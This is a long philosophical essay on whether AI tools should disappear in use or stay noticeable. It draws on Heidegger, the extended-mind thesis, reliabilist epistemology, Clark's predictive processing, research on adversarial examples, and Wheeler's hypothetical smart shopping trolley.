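# Seamless reliance on AI and epistemic responsibility: should AI tools be designed to stay noticeable?

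## Tools that disappear in use, extended minds and responsible belief

People who use a tool often and well tend to stop noticing it. A driver thinks about the road and not the pedals. Philosophers call such a tool "transparent", and many interface designers treat transparency as a mark of good design. AI complicates that ideal because an AI tool gives users judgements, some of which are wrong. Someone who no longer notices the tool may adopt a wrong judgement without ever considering it.

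In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler builds a hypothetical case from a real device, the iCart. This was a shopping trolley with a display in its handle that showed which of three health categories a product fell into, and shoppers who used it changed their behaviour. Wheeler imagines a later model in which a deep learning network, a program that learns its categories from examples, sorts the products and the display shows a simple colour. A practised user checks the colour by habit as she reaches for products. Occasionally the network puts a product in a category the shopper would never have chosen. She follows the colour without noticing anything wrong, and goes home with a few unhealthy snacks that she believes are good for her.

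The trolley has made a strange error, one that a competent human would not make or expect. A network makes the same kind of error when it fails to recognise a car in a photograph after changes too small for the eye to see. An error about snacks does little harm, as Wheeler grants, but similar networks help to predict heart disease and guide financial decisions.

Wheeler thinks designers should sometimes keep AI tools noticeable while people use them. In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) reply that people can use AI without noticing it and still believe responsibly, as long as they would become aware of it if something went wrong. The two sides' shared vocabulary comes from phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience) and from theories of mind and knowledge.

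### The hammer and the cane

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger used hammering to illustrate how people ordinarily deal with things. A carpenter learns more about what a hammer is by driving nails with it than by staring at it. While the work goes well, a skilled carpenter is absorbed in the hammering and has no conscious experience of the hammer as a separate object with a certain weight and shape.

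Heidegger called this way of encountering a tool readiness-to-hand. To be fully ready-to-hand, he wrote, a tool "must, as it were, withdraw", so that the carpenter is concerned with the thing being made. On Heidegger's account, practical activity still has its own kind of sight, an awareness of what the job calls for, which guides the carpenter's hand and keeps the work from being automatic.

A tool becomes unready-to-hand when something disturbs the work. Heidegger distinguished equipment that is unusable, missing or in the way. A driver with a puncture encounters the tyre in this mode, as damaged equipment that has interrupted a journey. Someone who measures the same tyre's mass for its own sake encounters it as present-at-hand, an object whose properties don't depend on what anyone wants to do with it.

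Unreadiness-to-hand covers a wide range of cases. Wheeler contrasts an expert driver who compensates almost without thinking for a slightly weak clutch with a mechanic who has to reason about a recurring engine fault. Roughly, the more a device intrudes on experience, the more its user has to think about it. Perfect withdrawal may hardly ever happen. Cappuccio and Wheeler, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* summarises, regard it as an ideal state because skilled activity almost never runs quite smoothly and a faint awareness of one's own moving body never really goes away. A tool that is transparent in use has therefore largely dropped out of its user's attention.

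When a hammer's head comes loose, the work stops and the carpenter looks at the hammer. The supermarket trolley lacks this built-in protection, because a wrong colour on its display looks just like a right one. Nothing is unusable, missing or in the way, so the failure need not draw the shopper's attention to the trolley, and the shopping goes on.

The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty supplied the other standard example, which is closer to what AI tools do. He wrote that a blind man's cane "has ceased to be an object for him", in a passage that Reynolds quotes and criticises in *Merleau-Ponty, World-Creating Blindness, and the Phenomenology of Non-Normate Bodies*. On his account, the far end of the cane has become a sensitive zone, where the man feels the kerb without thinking about the pressure in his palm. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, explains that a hammer changes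 the world, whereas a cane gives its user access to it, much as eyes and ears do. This difference matters because a bad instrument of access can leave its user with false beliefs.

Research on sensory substitution gives the cane example some empirical support. In one set-up that Wheeler describes, a camera on a blind person's head or shoulder drives an array of small vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After a short adaptation period, people who control the camera themselves can judge the number, relative size and position of distant objects, and they normally stop feeling the vibrations. Some can deliberately bring the vibrations back into awareness, but then they lose the experience of the distant scene.

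Reynolds objects that Merleau-Ponty's account of the cane rests on a sighted person's simulation of blindness. Merleau-Ponty suggested that anyone who tries out a cane will after a while have it "in hand". Reynolds doubts that a blindfolded sighted person does more than add an object to the body, and draws on John Hull, who lost his sight late and came to describe blindness as a change in the whole body's relation to the world. A cane also stops being transparent for reasons unrelated to its user's skill, as when a stranger shouts at a blind man as if he were deaf, or a crossing has no audible signal. The objection does not refute the general idea of transparency, but it shows that whether a tool disappears in use depends on the surroundings as well as on practice, and that philosophers' confident descriptions of other people's experience deserve some suspicion.

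Handling a tool that carries information is only part of the skill of using it. Andrada (2020), in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, adopts Richard Heersmink's distinction between procedural transparency, which is ease in operating a device, and informational transparency, which is ease in understanding what it displays. The shopper needs both before she can use the colour code without noticing it. She has to glance at the handle without planning to and take green as "healthy" without working it out.

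### Unnoticed is different from understood

Engineers and regulators usually use "transparent" in a different sense, to mean that someone can understand how an AI system works. "Explainable" is a less confusing word for this. Whether a system is explainable depends on the person, since a hardware engineer may fully understand a computer whose owner has no idea how it works.

Explainability and transparency in use can each occur without the other. A mechanic completely understands a bicycle with a slipping chain, but the rider can think of little except the chain, so the bicycle is explainable but not transparent in use. The owner of a phone with face recognition lifts it and starts reading, with no idea how the recognition works, so the phone is transparent in use but, to that owner, unexplained. Wheeler calls this relation a "double dissociation", borrowing a term that psychologists use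 when each of two capacities can fail while the other survives.

Deep learning networks can be smooth to use even though their verdicts are very hard to explain. Wheeler notes that engineers understand how such a network learns, but in many cases nobody can give the principles by which the trained network reaches its verdicts. Making the network's interface more noticeable would not change that. If a trolley chimed before each colour, the chime would draw the shopper's attention to the verdict but would not explain it.

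The word "opaque" is also ambiguous. In the debate over seamless AI, an opaque tool is one that its user notices, so a road sign is opaque even though everybody understands it. But philosophers do not always use the word this way. Naeem and Hauser describe a cardiologist who suspects a fault in her surgical AI and thereby makes it opaque, meaning that she notices it. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call deep networks opaque black boxes, meaning that nobody can see why they behave as they do. "Noticeable" and "inscrutable" are clearer words for these two meanings.

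### Otto's notebook

If a cane can work like a sense organ, perhaps some tools are part of the mind, as the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998. They began by comparing three ways to find out whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot. A person can rotate the shape in imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future, use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the imagined rotation as thinking, and the implant seems no different. But the button does the same job as the implant and differs only in being outside the skull.

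The comparison rests on the parity principle. When a part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it counts as part of the thinking for as long as it does so. Treating the cases differently because one happens outside the skull would assume the point in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers applied the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He also hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry serves the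 same function as Inga's memory.

An obvious reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answered that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, since he relies on the notebook as constantly as Inga relies on her memory. They also didn't think it was decisive that a thief could take the notebook, because drink or a surgeon could interfere with Inga's brain.

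They did not want every reference book to count as part of its reader's mind, so they picked out the features that make Otto's case convincing:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

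Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last condition is necessary. Andrada reports that later writers refer to "glue and trust" conditions, which require the resource to be available, easy to access and automatically endorsed.

Much of the worry about AI comes from automatic acceptance. A person who stops to check each entry in a notebook is using it as a reference work, so by this standard the notebook is not part of that person's memory. Automatic acceptance therefore helps make a tool part of someone's mind, but it also makes the tool's mistakes easier to miss. Clark and Chalmers imagined a twin of Otto who had written down 51st Street by mistake, and they held that the twin believes the museum is on 51st Street. The twin made that mistake himself, whereas an AI tool may supply a verdict that its user has never endorsed. If Clark and Chalmers had insisted on the condition about past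 endorsement, it would exclude many such verdicts from the user's beliefs.

### Extended or embedded?

Many philosophers accept that thinking depends heavily on outside resources, but not that those resources are part of the mind. They hold that cognition is embedded, meaning that the mind stays within the body and a notebook or phone supports it from outside. Clark and Chalmers hold that cognition is sometimes extended, meaning that the outside resource is part of a person's thinking in the same way that brain tissue is.

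Wheeler illustrates the difference between extended and embedded minds with the loss of a phone that holds all of its owner's telephone numbers. If the phone is part of an extended memory, losing it is equivalent to losing some neurons. If it only supports an embedded mind, the loss may be disruptive and even distressing, but the owner's mental machinery is intact.

Errors also have a different status on the two views. On the extended view, a tool's misclassification can already be one of the user's unconscious beliefs, whereas on the embedded view it is a bad influence on a mind that has not yet formed the belief. Philosophers disagree over whether a tool must be transparent in use to count as part of the mind; Wheeler assumes that it must, without defending the assumption. But the shopper buys the same snacks on either view, and one can ask whether she believed responsibly without first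 deciding whether the tool is part of her mind.

### Believing responsibly

Believing responsibly means forming and keeping beliefs in a way that one can properly be held to account for. This differs from being right. Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a race has a true belief but gets no credit for it. In Naeem and Hauser's example, a driver who sees no stop sign at a junction and concludes that there is no need to stop believes responsibly, even though somebody could have taken the sign down.

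Naeem and Hauser work within reliabilism, a family of theories in which a belief's merit depends on how it was formed. A process is reliable if it produces far more true beliefs than false ones. The believer need not be able to explain why it does; people trusted their eyesight, for example, long before anyone understood the retina.

How reliably a person forms beliefs with a device depends on how they use it as well as on the device itself. Someone who knows that a watch runs five minutes slow can tell the time reliably by adding five minutes, while reading an excellent thermometer on the wrong scale is an unreliable way to tell the temperature. Similarly, an AI system's measured accuracy is not enough to establish how reliably a particular person forms beliefs with it.

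The version of reliabilism that Naeem and Hauser adopt requires both that the process be reliable and that the believer be in a position to notice if it stopped being reliable. Suppose the trolley's colours are right 99 times in 100. The shopper's process is then reliable, despite an occasional bad snack. But if she would carry on as before after a software update made the colours wrong half the time, she was not relying on the trolley responsibly even while it worked.

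Information that counts against her belief, which epistemologists call a defeater, could alert her. They distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater counts against the truth of the belief. For example, a cardiologist whose surgical AI suggests cutting a major vein knows from her training that the vein needs great care. An undercutting defeater counts against the reliability of the source. For example, a calculator's display flickers, and its user stops trusting the result, whatever the number is.

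The shopper would have a rebutting defeater if she knew that the product was mostly sugar, and an undercutting one if she had read that the trolleys were misclassifying cereals that week. Transparency in use makes undercutting defeaters easier to miss. She can draw on her knowledge of food without noticing the trolley, but signs that the trolley is failing often appear on the device itself, where a fluent user has stopped looking. Those signs have to be striking enough to regain her attention.

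## The case for tools that disappear in use

Designers often want users to stop noticing a device. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The Invisible Computer* (1998) that a computer should be "quiet, invisible, unobtrusive", and that the personal computer was none of these. He wanted to replace it with simple appliances, one for each activity. A good appliance would feel like "a natural extension of the person", a phrase quoted from the book in the Mail & Guardian's review.

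In *What's Wrong with the PC?*, a chapter of the same book, Norman points out that people want to write a letter, and hardly anyone wants to do word processing. Microsoft Word had 311 commands in 1992 and 1,033 five years later, and a letter-writer who has to search through them is thinking about Word instead of the letter. Norman preferred the kind of computer that tells a driver how far the car can go before the tank is empty. It measures the fuel and multiplies it by an estimate of how far the car has recently travelled on each litre, so the driver gets a useful answer without doing the arithmetic or operating anything.

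This ideal is less extreme than the word "invisible" suggests. Norman wanted warning lights to come on when a driver needs them, ideally early enough to prevent trouble. He also disliked interfaces that put an attractive screen over a complicated machine, and thought designers should make a simpler machine instead.

Web designers apply the same idea to much smaller interruptions. In *Steve Krug on Things that Make Us Think*, an excerpt from his handbook *Don't Make Me Think*, Krug imagines looking for vacancies on a company's site. A link marked "Jobs" needs no thought, but "Job-o-Rama" makes the visitor hesitate. Each hesitation lasts a fraction of a second and draws a little attention away from the task, and the hesitations add up because people are always deciding what to click on.

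Krug also doesn't want visitors to have to wonder whether something is an advertisement or part of the site. A designer can achieve this by making advertisements obvious. Disguising them would also stop visitors from wondering, but by misleading them. People can therefore use a page with little thought and be either well or badly informed about what they are looking at.

Practice can make even an awkward tool disappear in use. The computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wrote in *The World is not a Desktop* that "a good tool is an invisible tool", found that he could still type text-editor commands he had consciously forgotten. The philosopher Alva Noë gives the example of a doorknob, which people ordinarily don't have to identify before opening a door. "If you even notice the knob, it's potentially bad design", Noë writes in a passage quoted by Wheeler. Practised users work faster and have attention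 left for the harder parts of the task. A typist who had to hunt for each letter would keep losing track of the sentence.

### Seeing through the skin

For some people, much more than convenience depends on a tool disappearing in use. Paul Bach-y-Rita began the research on sensory substitution with a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. Some of its users had been blind from birth. Wheeler recounts that after adapting, users normally no longer felt the vibrations and could pick up the objects in front of them.

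Some blind users of sensory substitution systems have also reported phosphenes, which are experiences of light when no light enters the eye. It is controversial whether users of Bach-y-Rita's device literally see. Wheeler mentions a more cautious description, that their experience is no longer touch even if it is not quite vision. Either way, people who had never had sight gained a way to perceive things beyond their reach.

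If the device kept drawing attention to itself, perhaps with a distinctive buzz every few seconds to remind the wearer that a machine was producing the pattern, it could do more than annoy her. When she attends to the vibrations, she stops perceiving the distant scene, so frequent reminders might take away the perception that the device provides. She would feel only a pattern on her back and have to work out what it meant.

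Naeem and Hauser imagine a similar loss with EarSpeak, a fictional AI earpiece that names the objects in front of its wearer. When Saira, who is blind, first puts it on, the stream of words confuses her, and she has to pause to work out the room's layout. A year later, she is simply aware that there is a door ahead. If EarSpeak reminded her before every object that its descriptions might be wrong, she would have to pause and think again, as she did at first. Sighted people don't have to question their eyes at every door, and we would need a strong reason to demand the equivalent of Saira.

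EarSpeak may be a weaker example than the vibrating device because, as Naeem and Hauser acknowledge, nobody yet knows how much understanding speech depends on attending to it. The evidence for touch is better, though some of it comes from interested parties. Liviu Babitz, of the company that makes North Sense, a chest-mounted device that vibrates when its wearer faces north, told the BBC that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations although the device was working.

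### Minds that absorb their tools

Clark, who with Chalmers devised the example of Otto and his notebook, applied the designers' ideal in the philosophy of mind. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), which Simms (2017) summarises in a course handout, Clark contrasts technologies that fit people so well that they become "almost invisible in use" with technologies that repeatedly cause difficulty, require abilities that don't come naturally, and hold the user's attention even during routine work.

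Clark thinks human minds are special partly because they absorb tools. A passage introducing the essay *Natural Born Cyborgs?* describes them as "tailor-made to mix and match neural, bodily and technological ploys". On this view, someone who does a long multiplication with pencil and paper is thinking in a characteristically human way, and a rule that people must always treat their tools as separate from themselves would work against human nature.

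Clark extends the argument to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that as people work more with AI, they should remember that it is their basic nature to build "hybrid thinking systems", which fluidly take in resources from outside the body. He asks them to rethink the threats and promises of AI in that light. This is a reason not to treat every close partnership with a machine as a corruption of human thought. It doesn't show which partnerships are good, since people can easily absorb bad tools too.

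In *New humans?* (2018), Carter, Clark and Palermos concluded that tools that extend the mind should be designed, in normal operation, to "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, careful, conscious attention. They compared such tools to guests who should be able to join a party without having to show their invitations repeatedly at the door. Wheeler, who wants some AI tools to stay noticeable, takes them to mean that a tool must be transparent in use to become part of the mind.

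The comparison raises a question about uninvited guests. Carter and his co-authors recognized this question and examined what people need to be justified in beliefs they form with such tools.

### Knowledge seems to need a gatekeeper

Knowing something seems to take more than having a reliable source. The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard imagines a man called Temp, who judges a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are all true, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because his accuracy doesn't come from his own ability. Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, compares the case to admiring a darts player and then learning that the dart steers itself.

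Pritchard thinks Otto does better than Temp. Otto realises that his memory is failing, decides to use a notebook to make up for it, and takes care to keep the notebook always at hand. This effort earns him credit for the beliefs he gets from the notebook.

Clark objects that he and Chalmers deliberately didn't describe Otto as having assessed his notebook's reliability. People don't ordinarily assess their own memories this way. They just remember. If Otto keeps checking whether the notebook is reliable, it is only a reference book and not part of his mind. But if he never considers its reliability, the beliefs he gets from it don't look like knowledge, at least to philosophers who share Pritchard's intuition. So it seems that Otto can't both have an extended mind and know the museum's address.

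Pritchard himself recognizes that conscious checking can't be required in every case. A small child learns about her surroundings by looking at them, with no idea why her eyes are reliable. He therefore allows that a person can acquire knowledge through an unexamined device if its results have to fit with the rest of the person's beliefs and the person would respond to a mismatch. Orestis Palermos similarly proposes that someone may trust a process without reflection so long as they could become aware that it was unreliable in certain circumstances. Naeem and Hauser's requirement for responsible use of AI is of the same kind.

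Clark thinks even this requires too much conscious awareness. He borrows Fred Adams's example of cataract patients who receive replacement lenses. They can trust what they see from the first moment, without knowing what makes the lenses reliable. Clark grants that most new tools are different, because people tend to examine them consciously at first.

### Checking without noticing

Clark's solution is that the brain can do the vetting unconsciously. He relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, an error signal leads the brain to revise its guess until it accounts for the input. On this theory, perceiving a cup on a desk means having found a guess that explains the input.

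The brain also estimates how reliable each source of error signals is in the circumstances, and gives more weight to signals from more reliable sources. On a foggy day, for example, it relies less on sight. This estimated reliability is called precision. It is the inverse of a signal's variance, so a source whose readings vary widely has low precision.

The simplest version of the calculation is an average in which each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose a thermometer reads 24 degrees and a person judges from the feel of the air that it is 18. If the thermometer's variance is 1 and the variance of the person's judgment is 4, the weights are 1 and 0.25, and the combined estimate is 22.8 degrees. If the thermometer becomes erratic and its variance rises to 16, its weight falls to 0.0625 and the combined estimate drops to 19.2. The person relies less on the thermometer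 without having to decide to, provided that something has raised the estimate of its variance.

To show how this could happen, Clark changes the story of Temp so that the helper takes every Wednesday off and the readings that day are wrong. A new character, Temp2, sees the word "Wednesday" on her computer screen before work. Over time her brain learns to associate the word with bad readings, and on Wednesdays she looks at the thermometer without taking in what it shows. She never consciously notices that she distrusts the thermometer. If the helper started taking Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust.

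Otto's brain also assesses what he reads in his notebook, just as it assesses what he remembers, and it can give either source a high or a low weight. This assessment doesn't require Otto to examine the notebook as an object, so the notebook can be part of his mind without his relying on it blindly. Clark describes this as a sophisticated form of reliabilism, in which the brain can estimate how reliable its own sources are.

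### How much can unconscious checking catch?

In *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, Facchin finds a conflict within Clark's theory. In predictive processing, attending to something means giving high weight to the error signals that come from it. Clark also holds that the brain uses a phone or notebook because it expects precise information from it. Facchin concludes that people attend to the tools that extend their minds, which means those tools have not disappeared.

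Sensory substitution suggests a reply, because people who use Bach-y-Rita's device depend heavily on signals from their skin but are aware of the object in front of them. Giving weight to a signal may direct attention to what the signal is about and leave the device unnoticed. Facchin prefers to drop the requirement that mind-extending tools be transparent in use. That would rescue Clark's theory, but it would also weaken the argument for letting tools past the gatekeepers, because a tool could then be part of someone's mind while they were inspecting it.

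A more practical problem is that the brain has to learn unconscious checking from mistakes. Temp2's errors follow a pattern and come with a cue, and in the story her brain eventually gets evidence from her surroundings that the readings were wrong. Users of the vibrating device can learn even more easily, because they feel the pattern change as they move the camera and know at once that they have misjudged when they reach for an object and miss it.

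The shopper with the smart trolley has almost none of this. No cue marks the products that the network misclassifies, and an unhealthy snack can still taste good. If the colours are right 99 times in 100, it is reasonable for her brain to give them a high weight, but the one wrong colour gets the same weight as the rest. Clark says that the unconscious mechanisms favour sources that track the truth, "or at any rate" sources that lead to successful behaviour. Someone reaching for a cup will rarely succeed without accurate information about where it is, but the shopper's trip can go smoothly while her belief about the snack is false.

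Some of Clark's own examples show how such a mechanism can mislead. A hollow mask seen from behind at a modest distance looks like an ordinary face with the nose sticking out, because a lifetime of seeing faces outweighs the visual evidence that the mask is hollow. Clark also cites research on implicit bias to show that people learn associations without being aware of it. The research does show this, but a bias is not a good example of careful vetting. Temp2 is an invented character whom Clark offers as a plausible possibility, not an experimental result.

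Clark's answer explains how people can know things through tools they never consciously examine, which removes the general argument that a responsible user must keep checking. But the protection it describes is strong when mistakes are frequent, follow a pattern and soon have noticeable effects, and weak against a rare, strange error whose consequences arrive late or never.

### What is left for conscious thought

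Clark still sees value in conscious checking. If a calculator shows a number far from his rough estimate, he can ask whether the device is faulty or he pressed the wrong key. A golfer whose ball lands in the rough can ask which part of the swing went wrong. People can also teach one another how to test their sources, which helps them cope when conditions change. Clark calls this kind of questioning "icing on the cake" for having a mind, but grants that it matters greatly for knowledge.

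Design can also support vigilance. Clark borrows Krist Vaesen's example of Sissi, who operates an airport security scanner. Her work is so dull that her attention lapses, and she could miss suspicious objects. Newer scanners therefore occasionally project a false image of a suspicious object, which keeps her alert and lets supervisors check whether she is. These images sharpen her attention to the contents of the bags without making her think about the scanner, so it can remain transparent in use.

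Clark ends the 2015 paper by asking how designers and users can be properly cautious while still aiming to absorb new tools deeply into their thinking. Some of that caution can come before anyone uses the tool. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* calls for a critical look at the values that designers build into mind-forming technologies, and at the legal and economic framework in which companies develop them. A blind person crossing a road could then rely on a device that others had already examined.

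## The case for AI tools that stay noticeable

Examining a device before anyone uses it catches only the errors that the examiners think to look for. A rare, strange error may first appear during use, when only the user could catch it and the user has stopped noticing the device. Wheeler concludes that designers should sometimes keep users aware of the AI tools they are using.

Wheeler first made the argument in *The reappearing tool*. It runs as follows:

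1. Deep learning networks sometimes classify things differently from the people who use them.
2. Companies are building these networks into devices that guide what people do, so the networks' classifications influence everyday behaviour.
3. A fluent user doesn't attend to the device, and will sometimes miss the difference or notice it too late to put things right.
4. If tools can be part of the mind, a device that disappears in use is at least on the way to being part of its user's mind. The network's classifications would then be among the user's own unconscious beliefs.
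5. Designers should therefore resist the urge to make such devices transparent in use.

The claim about unconscious beliefs strengthens the case for noticeable tools, but the case doesn't depend on it. People judge one another for prejudices they don't know they have, and Wheeler thinks they would presumably judge a user for the network's classifications in the same way.

James Kozloski of IBM had patented a "cognitive assistant" that would monitor its owner's activity, learn the patterns of the owner's life and work out what information the owner needed next. In this paper, Wheeler imagines a wearable assistant of this kind that classifies situations and projects the results into its wearer's field of view. The wearer would notice some odd classifications in time because they would clash with what she could see for herself. Others might slowly change how she classified other people, and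 do social damage before she realised.

Wheeler argues that an AI device could go unnoticed in use even when it does something as sophisticated as judging a situation, which may seem harder to overlook than a faint vibration on the skin. The human brain constantly categorises and draws inferences without its owner noticing, so sophistication alone doesn't keep a process in awareness. Being outside the body doesn't either, since people stop noticing a hammer while they use it. Wheeler leaves open how many AI devices will become transparent in use, but his argument requires only that some do.

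### How strange errors arise

Wheeler's evidence that networks classify things differently from people comes from adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the network's answer.

Wheeler's example of a network failing to recognise cars comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The network had learned from about 10 million YouTube images, and the researchers had added a classifier that separated cars from everything else. It recognised the cars in randomly selected photographs but not in slightly altered copies that looked the same to a person. A different network labelled a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches.

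The contrast with human vision was sharper for handwritten digits. A network still identified 51 per cent of the digits when the researchers added so much random noise that they were hardly readable, but it identified none of the adversarial digits, which people could read easily.

Different networks also shared some of these errors. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to mislead one network, then gave them to another network trained on a separate set of digits. The second network got about 6 per cent wrong, and 43 per cent when the alterations were somewhat larger. Random changes of that larger size caused errors on fewer than 3 per cent. A company that replaced one network with another might therefore keep some of the same errors, and a second network would be an imperfect check on the first.

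In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because deep networks behave too simply, rather than because the networks are complex or fit the training examples too closely, as earlier explanations held. Much of the networks' behaviour is linear, which means roughly that they add up a large number of weighted inputs. Thousands of changes, each too small to see, can therefore shift the total a long way. On this account, the same simplicity explains why different networks share errors.

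A network may sometimes respond to the kind of evidence a person would use, even when that evidence is too faint for a person to see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the tiny changes that mislead networks can contain features people recognise. When the researchers averaged the changes that misled several networks, a frog-like shape emerged.

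A bigger weakness in Wheeler's evidence is that somebody has to construct an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs might rarely or never turn up among ordinary images, though they didn't know how often they occur. Wheeler thinks it "very likely" that a trolley's output in a real shop would sometimes conflict with its user's judgment, but altered photographs of cars can't establish that for unaltered boxes of cereal. Naeem and Hauser have a separate reply to his use of adversarial examples. His argument needs only the more modest claim that any network that learns from examples will make some mistakes, and that these won't necessarily be mistakes a person would make or expect.

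Designers can include adversarial examples in a network's training, which Goodfellow and colleagues found also reduced errors on ordinary handwritten digits. Wheeler doubts that this training solves the problem, and compares it to flattening a lump under a carpet, which tends to come up somewhere else. Ten years after the car result, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features* still described the weakness as a significant risk for practical uses of neural networks.

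The systems of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable than the networks of 2013, and the old error rates don't apply to them. The car result is useful as history because it showed that a network can do well on ordinary images and still fail where no person would. It is not evidence of how often a current product fails this way. Someone would have to measure that on the product itself, in the conditions where people use it.

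### The wrong colour on the trolley

Wheeler applied the argument to a supermarket trolley in a second paper, published in French as *Entre la transparence et l’intrusion des machines intelligentes* (2023). His example seems to be based on a real trolley called iCART, the "intelligent Consumer Alerting Retail Trolley", which Kallehave, Skov and Tiainen describe in *Reducing the Paradox of Choice*. When a shopper put a product in the trolley, a screen labelled it Eat Most, Eat Less or Eat Least. These categories came from a label that the Danish food authority had devised, along with a table for calculating each product's category. Anyone who doubted a classification could, in principle, redo the calculation.

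Wheeler's imagined trolley has a deep learning network in place of the table. Suppose the network gives a green light to a cereal bar that the shopper would class with the sweets if she thought about it. In her first week with the trolley, she might question the light. After a few months, she glances at the handle and drops the bar in without considering that the light could be wrong. She knows enough about sugar to reject it, so in the terms used earlier, she has a rebutting defeater but doesn't use it.

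A more noticeable display would make her aware that the trolley was rating the bar as healthy, and she could then ask herself whether she agreed. This would help with the cereal bar, because she has her own opinion about sugary snacks, but it would help less with a ready meal. Three nutrition experts told iCART's designers that shoppers usually find processed food hard to assess and that most don't bother with the nutrition label. So the shoppers who would gain most from a health-rating trolley are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

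Another difficulty is that users can notice that they disagree with a tool without knowing which of them is right. In a trial of the real trolley, five households shopped with a prototype in a Danish supermarket. It was a "Wizard of Oz" study, where a hidden person does some of the machine's work. Several shoppers were surprised by how poorly certain products scored, carrot buns among them, and some changed their choice when the trolley suggested an alternative. They had evidently noticed the verdict and compared it with what they believed, as Wheeler would want. But a shopper would be just as surprised whether the trolley was right or wrong about the buns, so she would still have to find out whether the score was correct.

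Wheeler calls the network's odd verdicts "divergent", and a divergent verdict can be correct. He acknowledges that deep learning routinely outperforms human experts in many fields. In those fields, a user who overruled the machine whenever they disagreed would make more mistakes than one who never noticed the disagreements. So a noticeable display helps only if noticing a disagreement leads people to investigate, perhaps by turning the packet over and reading the ingredients.

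AI trolleys have since reached real shops, though not necessarily to rate food. *Shoppers spend more when using smart carts* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that major supermarket chains are using or trying out trolleys with tablets that offer personalised recommendations, directions around the shop and payment without a checkout. Researchers at Bayes Business School in London examined 12,418 shopping sessions over a month at a German chain and found that shoppers who used the technology spent 32 per cent more on average than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the trolleys changed anyone's choices, since people with more to buy may have been more likely to use the tablet. But it suggests a commercial obstacle to Wheeler's proposal, because a shop that profits from smooth recommendations has little reason to encourage customers to question them.

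### Music, not muzak

Wheeler thinks AI tools disappear through skilled use, so he can look to interface design for a remedy. The media theorist Mark Hansen explains differently how digital media influence people without their awareness. He points out that much of the activity consists of machines communicating with each other too quickly for human consciousness to follow. If that were the whole problem, a more noticeable display would always arrive too late, and Hansen responds by rethinking what consciousness is. Wheeler's more conservative remedy is for designers to interrupt users' habit of not looking.

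He begins with the architect Usman Haque, who wanted intelligent buildings to hold "conversations" with the people inside them. In *Evolving Sonic Environment*, a project by Haque and Davis, people walked around inside a network of simple processing units linked by sound. Their movements changed the sound, and each unit adjusted itself using a learning rule. Over time the network learned to distinguish different patterns of occupancy, often using categories that a human observer might not have used.

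Nobody was trying to fool this network, so it shows a mismatch with human classifications under more ordinary conditions than the altered cars do. But it adapted to its visitors without anyone teaching it human categories, so the mismatch is less surprising than it would be in a trolley trained on nutritional ratings.

Haque's conversations would let people compare their own idea of a space with the machine's. For example, a building that mistook a silent reading room for an empty one might ask before switching off the lights. The occupants would treat the building as another intelligence with its own view, and they would discover its mistakes through the conversation.

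Wheeler thinks this goes too far for most purposes. People don't normally want to risk a misunderstanding or an argument with their technology. A shopper with forty items to buy would soon tire of discussing each one with her trolley, and might start agreeing with it to save time.

Wheeler illustrates something less demanding with a story about background music from the musician David Byrne's book *How Music Works*. Studies in the 1930s found that American workers were alert at some times of day and sluggish at others, but their employers wanted steady output. The Muzak Corporation supplied calm music for the energetic hours and slightly livelier music for the slow ones. It recorded versions of popular tunes with the changes in pitch and volume flattened so that nothing stood out. Someone at the company described the result as music to be heard but not listened to.

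A transparent AI tool, like muzak, can change what people do without their realising it. Wheeler would sometimes prefer technology to be like ordinary music, which people notice even when nothing has gone wrong. Most music doesn't challenge its listeners or make them uncomfortable, and he doesn't want most AI tools to either. They should be noticeable enough for users to check whether a tool's verdicts match their own view while carrying on with the skilled activity.

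The comparison explains Wheeler's goal better than it explains how to build a tool that meets it. People can also stop hearing music they once listened to, particularly when the same piece plays every day. Similarly, users who notice a display in its first week might no longer notice it by the end of the year.

### The road-sign model

In the second paper, Wheeler describes this middle ground more exactly. Wheeler returns to Heidegger's range of disturbances and looks for a "sweet spot" near the mild end, close to the driver's slightly weak clutch, where a device enters its user's awareness with little or no disruption to what she is doing.

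Signs do this routinely. In Heidegger's example, someone who knows the weather takes the south wind as a sign of rain. She realises both that rain is likely and that she will have to use her own skills to deal with it. Wheeler adds the example of a driver looking for Edinburgh Castle who sees a sign pointing right. She takes in the sign while still driving normally, and realises that she must now use her other driving skills to make the turn.

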